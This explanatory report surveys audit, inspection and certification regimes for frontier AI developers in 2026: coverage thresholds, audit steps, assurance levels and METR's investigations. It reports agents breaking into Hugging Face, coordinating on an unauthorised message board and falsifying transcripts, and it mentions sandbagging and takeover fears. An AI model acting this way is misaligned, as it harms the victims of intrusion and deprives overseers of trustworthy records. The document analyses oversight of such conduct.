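# Certification and inspection regimes for frontier AI developers

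## What it means to audit, inspect or certify an AI developer

In a certification or inspection regime for frontier AI developers, someone outside a company checks how it builds, tests and guards its most capable AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The examiner (an auditor, evaluator, verifier or inspector) may be a private firm, a government agency or, in some proposals, an international body. Most of these regimes focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, for instance from a biological weapon that a model helped someone build or from a model that escapes its developer's control.

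As of December 2026, the European Union and a few American states have laws in this area. The US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none of them. Six large companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. People in this debate often use the words audit, inspection and certification interchangeably, though they differ in who has the power to examine a developer and in what happens afterwards.

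### The terms

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find security holes in software or whether it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. It is similar to a crash test for a car. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that assessors still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to, and that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system.

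An *audit* of a company covers much more than its product. It resembles the yearly audit of company accounts, in which managers prepare the accounts and an outside accountant samples the records, questions staff and reports whether the accounts meet accounting rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an equivalent for AI developers, in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper uses *verification* more narrowly, to mean confirming a particular claim, such as how much computation went into training a model.

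One reason to examine the whole company, and not just its models, is that risk also comes from the hardware and from how managers make decisions. A model could pass every test while the files that contain it are easy to steal. A model can also do harm inside the company before any customer has used it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can support. They range from AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to AAL-4, where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at AAL-1, recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

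An *inspection* differs from an audit in where the examiner's right of access comes from. It is an examination by, or on the orders of, a public or international authority that can demand access, as a hygiene inspector can demand to see a restaurant's kitchen. By that definition, some of the US government's testing is not inspection, because developers take part voluntarily. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that, under an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

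*Certification* is a formal statement by a recognised body that a developer, a model or a country meets a standard. When an aviation authority certifies a new aircraft design, for example, airlines and passengers rely on the certificate without repeating the tests. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an aircraft design stays largely fixed once certified, whereas developers alter their models and the surrounding software all the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses when the conditions no longer hold.

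Certification can also be optional, unlike type approval for airliners. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have let AI companies opt into certification by third-party panels, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). That version stalled in 2025. By June 2026 the bill's sponsor was amending it to work alongside another bill, AB 1405, as MLex reported in *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The section on licensed verifiers discusses the bill further.

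*Accreditation* is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent, much as a state that requires roadworthiness tests for cars first approves the garages that carry them out. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the authority to revoke accreditation.

A *licence* is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as driving. AI bills use the word in two easily confused ways. Under the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, a federal official would license private examiners as independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office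 of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This is closer to accreditation than to licensing the developer.

### Safety frameworks and California's SB 53

An examiner needs a standard to judge a developer against, and for AI developers that standard is often a *safety framework*, a developer's own published rules for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. A typical rule commits the company to putting certain safeguards in place before release if tests show that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon. CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that American state bills and international rules both include a requirement to keep such a document.

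Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it on their websites, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They must also review the framework at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

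In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom listed the other safety provisions: a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whistleblower protections, and a civil penalty that the Attorney General can enforce. The list does not include outside audits. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits of developers by independent third parties, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, but the signed law does not.

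A published framework shows what a company has promised, but not whether its staff ran the promised tests, whether managers waited for the results, or whether the safeguards worked. The text may also be incomplete, since developers often redact these documents before publishing them, as CSIS observed. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a criminal might use a model to make a weapon would help the criminal. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and it is one of their main reasons for wanting experts with private access to check what the public cannot.

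SB 53 obliges developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a broken promise can also be a breach of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies have the power to verify their claims. The paper also says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Until it does, the Attorney General will probably depend a good deal on whistleblowers and on incident reports, which are filed after something has gone wrong. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and Illinois added yearly outside audits.

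### The parts of a regime

Whatever its name, a regime has to settle seven matters if outside examination is to change anything:

- *Coverage*: which companies and models fall under it.
- *Standard*: the rules that they have to meet.
- *Examiner*: who does the checking, and who vouches for the checker.
- *Access*: which models, records, premises and people the examiner can reach.
- *Finding*: what the examiner reports, and to whom.
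- *Consequence*: what happens to a company that fails.
- *Payment*: who bears the cost, and who chooses the examiner.

Restaurant hygiene is an example of a complete inspection regime. The law covers businesses that serve food, and a public official with a right to enter the kitchen inspects it against a hygiene code. Each visit produces a written result, and a filthy kitchen can be closed. The official's salary does not depend on the restaurant's owner.

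American arrangements for overseeing AI developers tend to lack a necessary part. SB 53 defines whom it covers, sets a standard of sorts and provides a penalty, but it doesn't require an examiner. Under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and review by the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In December they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But the accord is voluntary, so a damning audit would bring no legal penalty under it. Hatheway had raised the same objection to an earlier White House plan in May, arguing in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that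 reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. She also doubted that a review the companies helped to design would be independent.

A weakness in one part of a regime can undermine the strengths of another. A heavy fine deters little if the examiner sees only documents the company selects, and wide access is worth less if the examiner fears losing next year's contract. The following sections discuss each part in turn, starting with coverage, and then the regime's overall cost and its effect on competition.

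### Why demand rose in 2026

Pressure for outside examination was already growing in the spring. In April Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit serious software flaws. In June President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing. OpenAI went further and called for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release and for independent audits, according to The Decoder's article *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The outlet suspected that OpenAI was motivated by business interests as well as real concern about safety, because compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded companies.

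In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), described the break-in as potentially "a string of white-collar felonies if it were human". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the week the news broke. The break-in strengthened the case for looking inside companies, because a check limited to products in customers' hands would not have covered the test.

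By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported outside examination of their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because he feared that a group of agents could take control of "the entire internet" within six to twelve months, CNA reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside a developer with continuing access. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI. OpenAI also endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

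*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, listed third-party auditing among the measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. Supporters of auditing still disagree about what should happen when an auditor finds a problem. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to halt a model to a federal judge, CNA reported, whereas the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

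### The main arrangements in December 2026

The entries for the three congressional measures follow Hashim and colleagues, who compared them on December 4.

| Place or proposer | Status | Who examines | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | No outside examiner required | Civil penalty |
| Illinois, frontier AI law | Enacted | Outside auditor | See the section on yearly audits |
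| European Union, AI Act | In force | European Commission | Fines |
| White House, June order | In effect, voluntary | Federal agencies | No mandatory approval |
| White House, September accord | Signed, voluntary | External auditor hired by the company | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | House bill | IVOs | Government could block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | IVOs | No approval, so no release |
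| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary could block release |
| Anthropic | Draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Federal judge could halt the model |

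## Which developers are covered

Frontier AI laws mostly select companies for examination using numbers from the companies' own records, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the company's revenue. Officials can check these numbers more easily than a model's capabilities. But the numbers are only rough guides to danger, so a law can leave out a company with a dangerous model and cover one whose model is fairly harmless.

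### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training in which the model's attempts are scored). California uses the same threshold, and its definition, in the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use that much computing power, so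 coverage can begin before the model is finished.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower than Illinois's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that used less. Illinois allows no such exceptions, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model there, however capable it is.

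### Revenue and spending

The Illinois audit requirement applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that meets the law's training-compute threshold and, together with its affiliates (companies under common control), had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same compute and revenue figures for California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from another law firm, adds a requirement for New York of more than $100 million in compute costs. A 2025 bill text from the New York State Senate contained that cost test, so the two firms may be describing different versions of the law.

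Because revenue is measured over the preceding calendar year, a fast-growing company can be covered late. If a developer's revenue rose from $100 million in 2028 to $900 million in 2029, it would not become a large frontier developer in Illinois until January 2030.

In Congress, the first draft of what became the FRONTIER Act also relied on annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The version introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), replaced this with two tiers. To fall into either tier, a developer must meet thresholds for both revenue and AI spending, and must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

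| Rule | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | No test |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | Above 10^25 | No test | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Above 10^26 | Above $50 million over 36 months | At least $1 billion over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Above 10^26 | Above $5 billion over 36 months | At least $10 billion over 36 months |

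The bill's figures are totals for the preceding three years rather than yearly amounts, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* also explains. Revenue of $50 million over that period averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the Illinois threshold. The large tier therefore covers companies with far lower sales than the Illinois law does, if they spend heavily. Developers in this tier would need a yearly audit against their own safety rules, and those in the very large tier would also need a licensed private verifier.

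The bill's definition of AI spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating any AI, whether or not the work concerns frontier models. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball counts only spending that is predominantly for frontier AI research and development and the data it needs. Under the bill's definition, a company with a large conventional AI business could reach $1 billion with only a modest frontier programme.

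Some developers belong to much larger companies, so the treatment of affiliates also matters. Illinois counts affiliates under direct or indirect control. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control through an intermediary, so, read literally, it would exclude a parent company that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting error, but it could determine whether the parent's revenue counts.

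The July text of the bill sets obligations in tiers that depend on compute and money, although Saxena reported that the bill would set them according to what a system can do. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, also describes the requirements as tiered by the size of the developer.

### Four invented developers

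Suppose four companies offer general-purpose models in both Illinois and the EU. The first three have each trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

- *Alder* has spent $2 billion on AI over the past 36 months and earned $20 million in revenue over the same period.
- *Birch* has earned $600 million in each of the past three years and spent $3 billion on AI over the whole period.
- *Cedar* has earned and spent tens of billions of dollars over the past 36 months, with several billion in revenue last year.
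- *Dogwood* has the same revenue and spending as Cedar, but its largest model used 8 × 10^25 operations.

| Developer | Illinois audit requirement | EU presumption | FRONTIER Act, large tier | FRONTIER Act, very large tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | No | Yes | No | No |
| Birch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cedar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dogwood | No | Yes | No | No |

Birch's three-year revenue is $1.8 billion, which puts it well within the FRONTIER Act's large tier. It meets neither of the financial tests for the very large tier.

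The American rules don't cover Dogwood, despite its wealth, because its model used 8 × 10^25 operations and the threshold is 10^26. The EU presumption covers the model because the EU threshold is 10^25. If Dogwood later put more than 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning into the same model, the total would pass 10^26 and the American rules would apply.

Alder is exempt from every American requirement for outside examination because its sales are too low, even though it spends twice what the large tier requires and has trained a model as large as Cedar's. It would still have some lighter duties that apply to all frontier developers, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents.

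The reasons for taking revenue into account are not very persuasive for Alder. A company with few sales probably has few customers who could misuse its model, but the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk to include harm from developing or storing a model, as well as from using or releasing it. Thieves who copied Alder's model could do as much damage with it as with Cedar's. A small company may also struggle to pay for an audit, but one that can spend $2 billion on AI can probably afford it.

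Congress could close this gap by dropping the revenue test from the large tier. The compute and spending tests would still exclude companies that are small in any ordinary sense. Companies might also try to stay just below a threshold, which the section on new and smaller developers covers.

### Why compute is a weakening proxy

Laws use training compute because it has tended to rise with capability. Brundage and colleagues accept that such imperfect proxies are often easier to administer than direct measures and more predictable for companies. They also warn against tying a rule to one way of using computing power. Early regulation focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns general patterns from a large body of data. Pre-training still matters, but reinforcement learning and computation while a model is in use have grown in relative importance.

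The American definitions partly address this problem by including the operations used for reinforcement learning in the total. But the total doesn't show what the developer trained the model to do. Two models trained with 9 × 10^25 operations each could differ greatly in their ability to break into computer systems if one developer had devoted much more of the training to hacking tasks.

Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into the existing tests. A model can often give better results without further training if its operator lets it work longer on each problem. Dogwood could substantially improve its product this way without adding any operations to its legal total. A threshold for this kind of computation would also be awkward to write, because the amount depends on how each customer runs the model and can vary by task.

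More efficient training also weakens the proxy. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. A model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train this year would need 8 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^25 the year after. The American rules would cover the first version but not the later ones, although all three could do the same things. The halving rate is invented, but any steady gain in efficiency eventually has this effect.

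Developers can also use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The 2025 text from the New York State Senate would have covered models distilled from frontier models, regardless of how much compute their own training used. That is a sensible way to close one gap in coverage, though an examiner would need to know where a model's training data came from.

Compute is still a useful measure for identifying the leading companies, which tend to use efficiency gains to build stronger models, so their training runs are likely to stay above 10^26. The threshold is more likely to miss companies further behind whose models have nonetheless become dangerous, so it can cover too few companies if the aim is to examine everyone with a dangerous model. Cheaper chips also let more companies pass 10^26 with models that are no longer among the best, so a fixed threshold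 can cover too many companies if the aim is to examine only the leaders.

### Measuring capability directly

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. A system includes both a model and the software around it. This definition would not exempt Dogwood just for training efficiently or Alder for having few customers.

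One fault the paper acknowledges in the definition is that its scope depends on the pace of progress. When test scores rise slowly, the band between last year's best result and today's is narrow and, according to the paper, will probably contain very few systems. Rapid progress widens the band. But a long slowdown might give weaker companies time to catch up, which would raise the number of systems in the band, so the effect is hard to predict.

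Another fault is the focus on general ability. A model trained mainly on biological data might be poor at law and arithmetic but very good at helping to design a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues would leave such a model outside their definition of frontier AI, though they say it might still deserve an audit. They suggest that a regime could set one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, with any one of them enough for coverage.

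A legal test of capability would raise practical problems too. Someone would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law required an examination of its developer. A company could have a reason to make its model perform badly on the tests. It might also move in or out of coverage because a rival had released a better model, without changing its own. When a company plans a training run, it can forecast compute and spending much more easily than capability.

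Combining compute and capability seems more workable than using capability alone. Compute could serve as a first screen, with an official able to add a capable model below the threshold or exempt a harmless one above it. The EU's power to designate models is a partial version of this approach. Brundage and colleagues also mention rapid exemptions by technically knowledgeable regulators, but caution that any method will make some mistakes. Wide coverage could also lower the quality of audits, because a sudden rush of compulsory audits could encourage auditors to produce poor ones quickly.

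### Raising thresholds but not lowering them

Any fixed threshold will need revision. The U.S. House of Representatives text would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, increase, but not reduce, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication of the final rule.

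There is a good case for applying this restriction to the dollar amounts. Inflation gradually brings smaller companies over a fixed threshold, and an official should be able to correct for that. The restriction also gives companies below the threshold some certainty, because only their own growth or a new act of Congress could bring them under the rules. It would also prevent large developers from lobbying the official to extend costly duties to smaller rivals.

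The restriction is harder to defend for compute. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances can make a model dangerous with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the Under Secretary could not lower it, even after finding that models like Dogwood's had become dangerous or that an earlier increase was a mistake.

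Congress could lower the threshold itself, but it may not act quickly. In September, Saxena reported that Obernolte had called the progress of his AI bills "a frustratingly slow process". Congress could instead allow reductions in the compute threshold with the same 180 days' notice that the bill requires for increases, which would preserve much of the certainty companies want.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the Act's compute threshold. In Illinois, the legislature decides on any revisions, but the state's emergency management agency may recommend changes to the law in yearly reports that begin by January 2029.

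The FRONTIER Act's coverage thresholds may still change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte. The roundup describes changes concerning state laws, incident reporting and AI systems that help to build new models, but mentions no change to the thresholds.

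## What examiners check and what they have been allowed to see

Once a law covers a developer, the examiner needs to know what to look for and needs the developer to provide access to it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described how a thorough audit would work. Developers have so far accepted only shorter and narrower examinations, and they have usually had a large say in what the outside examiners saw and published.

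### The steps of an audit

Suppose Cedar, one of the invented developers from the previous section, claims that its filters stop a new model from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

The audit begins with a contract that sets its scope, its objectives and the auditor's responsibilities. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk, though a single audit may cover fewer: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They also want the auditor to write down the criteria for success or failure before testing, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results. For example, Cedar's auditor might decide that the claim fails if biologists posing as criminals get useful help in more than 2 of 500 attempts (the numbers are invented). The auditor should still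 be free to widen the inquiry later, because a narrow scope can let a company technically keep its promises while a serious risk goes unexamined.

At a minimum, the auditor needs to query the model through an API, the interface that outside programmers use, with generous query limits. API access alone would not be enough to test Cedar's claim properly, so the auditor would also want a version of the model without filters, to see how bad things could get if the filters failed, and perhaps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Written records matter too, including incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and accounts of how the company used its computing power, as do interviews, which can cover what was never written down.

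Because Cedar will worry about leaks, its auditors can work on its premises or on monitored laptops that it issues, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. Cedar, in turn, should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues think that if Cedar refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

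An auditor's evidence can be misleading in several ways. A test may not measure what it is supposed to, or may look nothing like real use. The testers may not try hard enough. The model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Customers may be using a different version from the one the company handed over. Cedar's auditor would have determined specialists try to get past the filters, compare the tested model with the one on sale, and read the release records to see whether managers waited for the results. The auditor could also put marker text in the test questions so that it could later check whether Cedar had trained a model on them.

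Few firms have experts in all of biology, computer security and corporate governance, so a lead auditor combines the work of specialists, takes responsibility for the overall judgement, and keeps records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. Cedar then sees the draft findings. It can correct factual errors and add context, and where appropriate its objections go into the final record. An arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes. Fairness requires letting Cedar respond, but this also gives the company a chance to soften the conclusions, so the paper proposes limiting this review to fixed points in the process.

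The finished report should state what the audit covered and left out, its assurance level, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. Cedar's board and senior executives would get the full text, and a regulator would too in some cases. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

The report should also state the conditions attached to each finding, such as the model version, the filter settings and how the model is offered to customers. If Cedar later loosened the filters, the finding about biological weapons would lapse until the auditor had looked again. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of checks to how fast things change, with a yearly or half-yearly review of governance and security, an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the model's day-to-day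 behaviour.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

The case for examining the whole company is that it helps auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*, a conclusion that is right about the part examined but misleading about the company as a whole.

The paper describes four ways of making this mistake. Developers run many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so the auditor may have examined the safest one. The same model can also become riskier after the audit, when engineers connect it to a new tool or change a filter. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, because a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software chains many small steps together. Finally, a company may guard its public service well but leave its model weights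 exposed on its own network, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested. According to the paper, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, the lead auditor would look at models and their surrounding software, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal what other documents leave out. A company that can't account for a tenth of its computing power may be hiding a training run or may not know what its machines are doing, and either would worry an auditor. Governance covers who can delay a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners. It also helps the auditor judge how far to trust everything else, since a risk assessment is less reliable if its writer was under pressure to approve the launch.

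An examiner who looks this widely sees more trade secrets, needs more kinds of expertise and has less time for each part. A hospital deciding whether to buy one AI product might learn more from a deep test of that product. Brundage and colleagues accept that an individual audit can concentrate on one part, as long as the report explains how that part relates to the rest of the company. For catastrophic risk, the wider examination still seems worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

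### Four levels of confidence

The AI Assurance Levels measure how sure the auditor is of its findings rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the examiner sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, including the model's written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about its practices, and everything outside the audited system | No glaring problem turned up in this system |
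| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the examiner | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | The full workings of every model, detailed computing records, internal messages about safety, and any process or decision | That the monitoring tools and hardware are sound, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
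| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, surprise visits, samples of hardware | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Even a determined attempt to deceive the examiners would have come to light |

An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months. Cedar's auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no sign that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If Cedar had a more dangerous model that it hadn't mentioned, the auditor would probably never learn of it. An AAL-2 audit takes months at least. The auditor repeats some of Cedar's own tests, reads the records of real release decisions and confirms that customers are using the model under examination. These checks can expose carelessness or a habit of reporting only flattering results.

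The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor assumes the company isn't lying. At AAL-3, a lead auditor stays for years, may look into anything and must be paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 adds several independent teams and physically tests chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would have to allow for cheating by the other.

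In January, they judged neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible. They thought AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon, and they marked both dates as uncertain. It is especially hard to prove that nothing is missing, because an employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and an auditor who relies on the company's own records may find no trace of either.

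### METR's reviews and its investigation at OpenAI

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access to models as ordinary customers. A few had more, including some government institutes. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests in areas including deception, long unsupervised tasks and hacking. Those tests examined a model before its release and did not cover the company itself.

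METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, went further by reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report, the company's own assessment of the danger that its models might work against it. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, so the rating isn't wholly independent, but it is modest.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a wider scope. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers). The developers also shared private information about the pace of progress and how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one after the developers approved which non-public facts it could disclose. According to The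 Decoder, the public report documented dozens of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved.

METR intends to repeat this exercise periodically instead of tying it to product releases. The exercise is probably more fairly described as AAL-1 with an unusually wide scope than as AAL-2. Its scope is closer to AAL-2 because it examines companies rather than single models, but much of the information about internal practices came from the companies themselves, whereas an AAL-2 auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence.

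In July METR called on developers to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI soon allowed METR to investigate how its agents came to break into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI on this work between July 29 and August 16. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, another safety research group, joined them on contract. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

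The investigators' main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

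At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and provided most of the rest. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to test whether a company has handed over everything, at least for records the examiner already knows about.

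The examiners could not query the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had more text than anyone could read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while.

The evidence was also open to doubt, because the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw only small and obvious cases but could not rule out others. The AALs mostly address the risk that a company deceives its auditor. Here the models had tampered with the record, so an honest company could have passed on false evidence without knowing it. Tamper-evident logs, which the scale requires only at AAL-4, would be useful at much lower levels.

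OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned repairs would help, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. That last omission looks more serious now that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

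OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public one. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Examiners who take no money can still depend on a company for future invitations. Wijk and colleagues knew that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by the substance.

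The investigation fits best at AAL-1 because it lasted six days, concerned a single incident and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Some of the work, such as the test for missing transcripts, was more thorough than that level requires. The investigators were establishing what had happened, not measuring OpenAI against a standard, so the investigation was not strictly an audit.

### Embedded evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

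METR's investigators had to wait for an invitation before each return visit, whereas an embedded evaluator would stay. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" when he matched Anthropic's pledge in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An employee's level of access would fall somewhere between AAL-2 and AAL-3 on the scale that Brundage and his co-authors propose. Employees can usually read their colleagues' messages, which the scale lists only at AAL-3, but they can't demand any document they like. METR gave a more exact definition in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wrote that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

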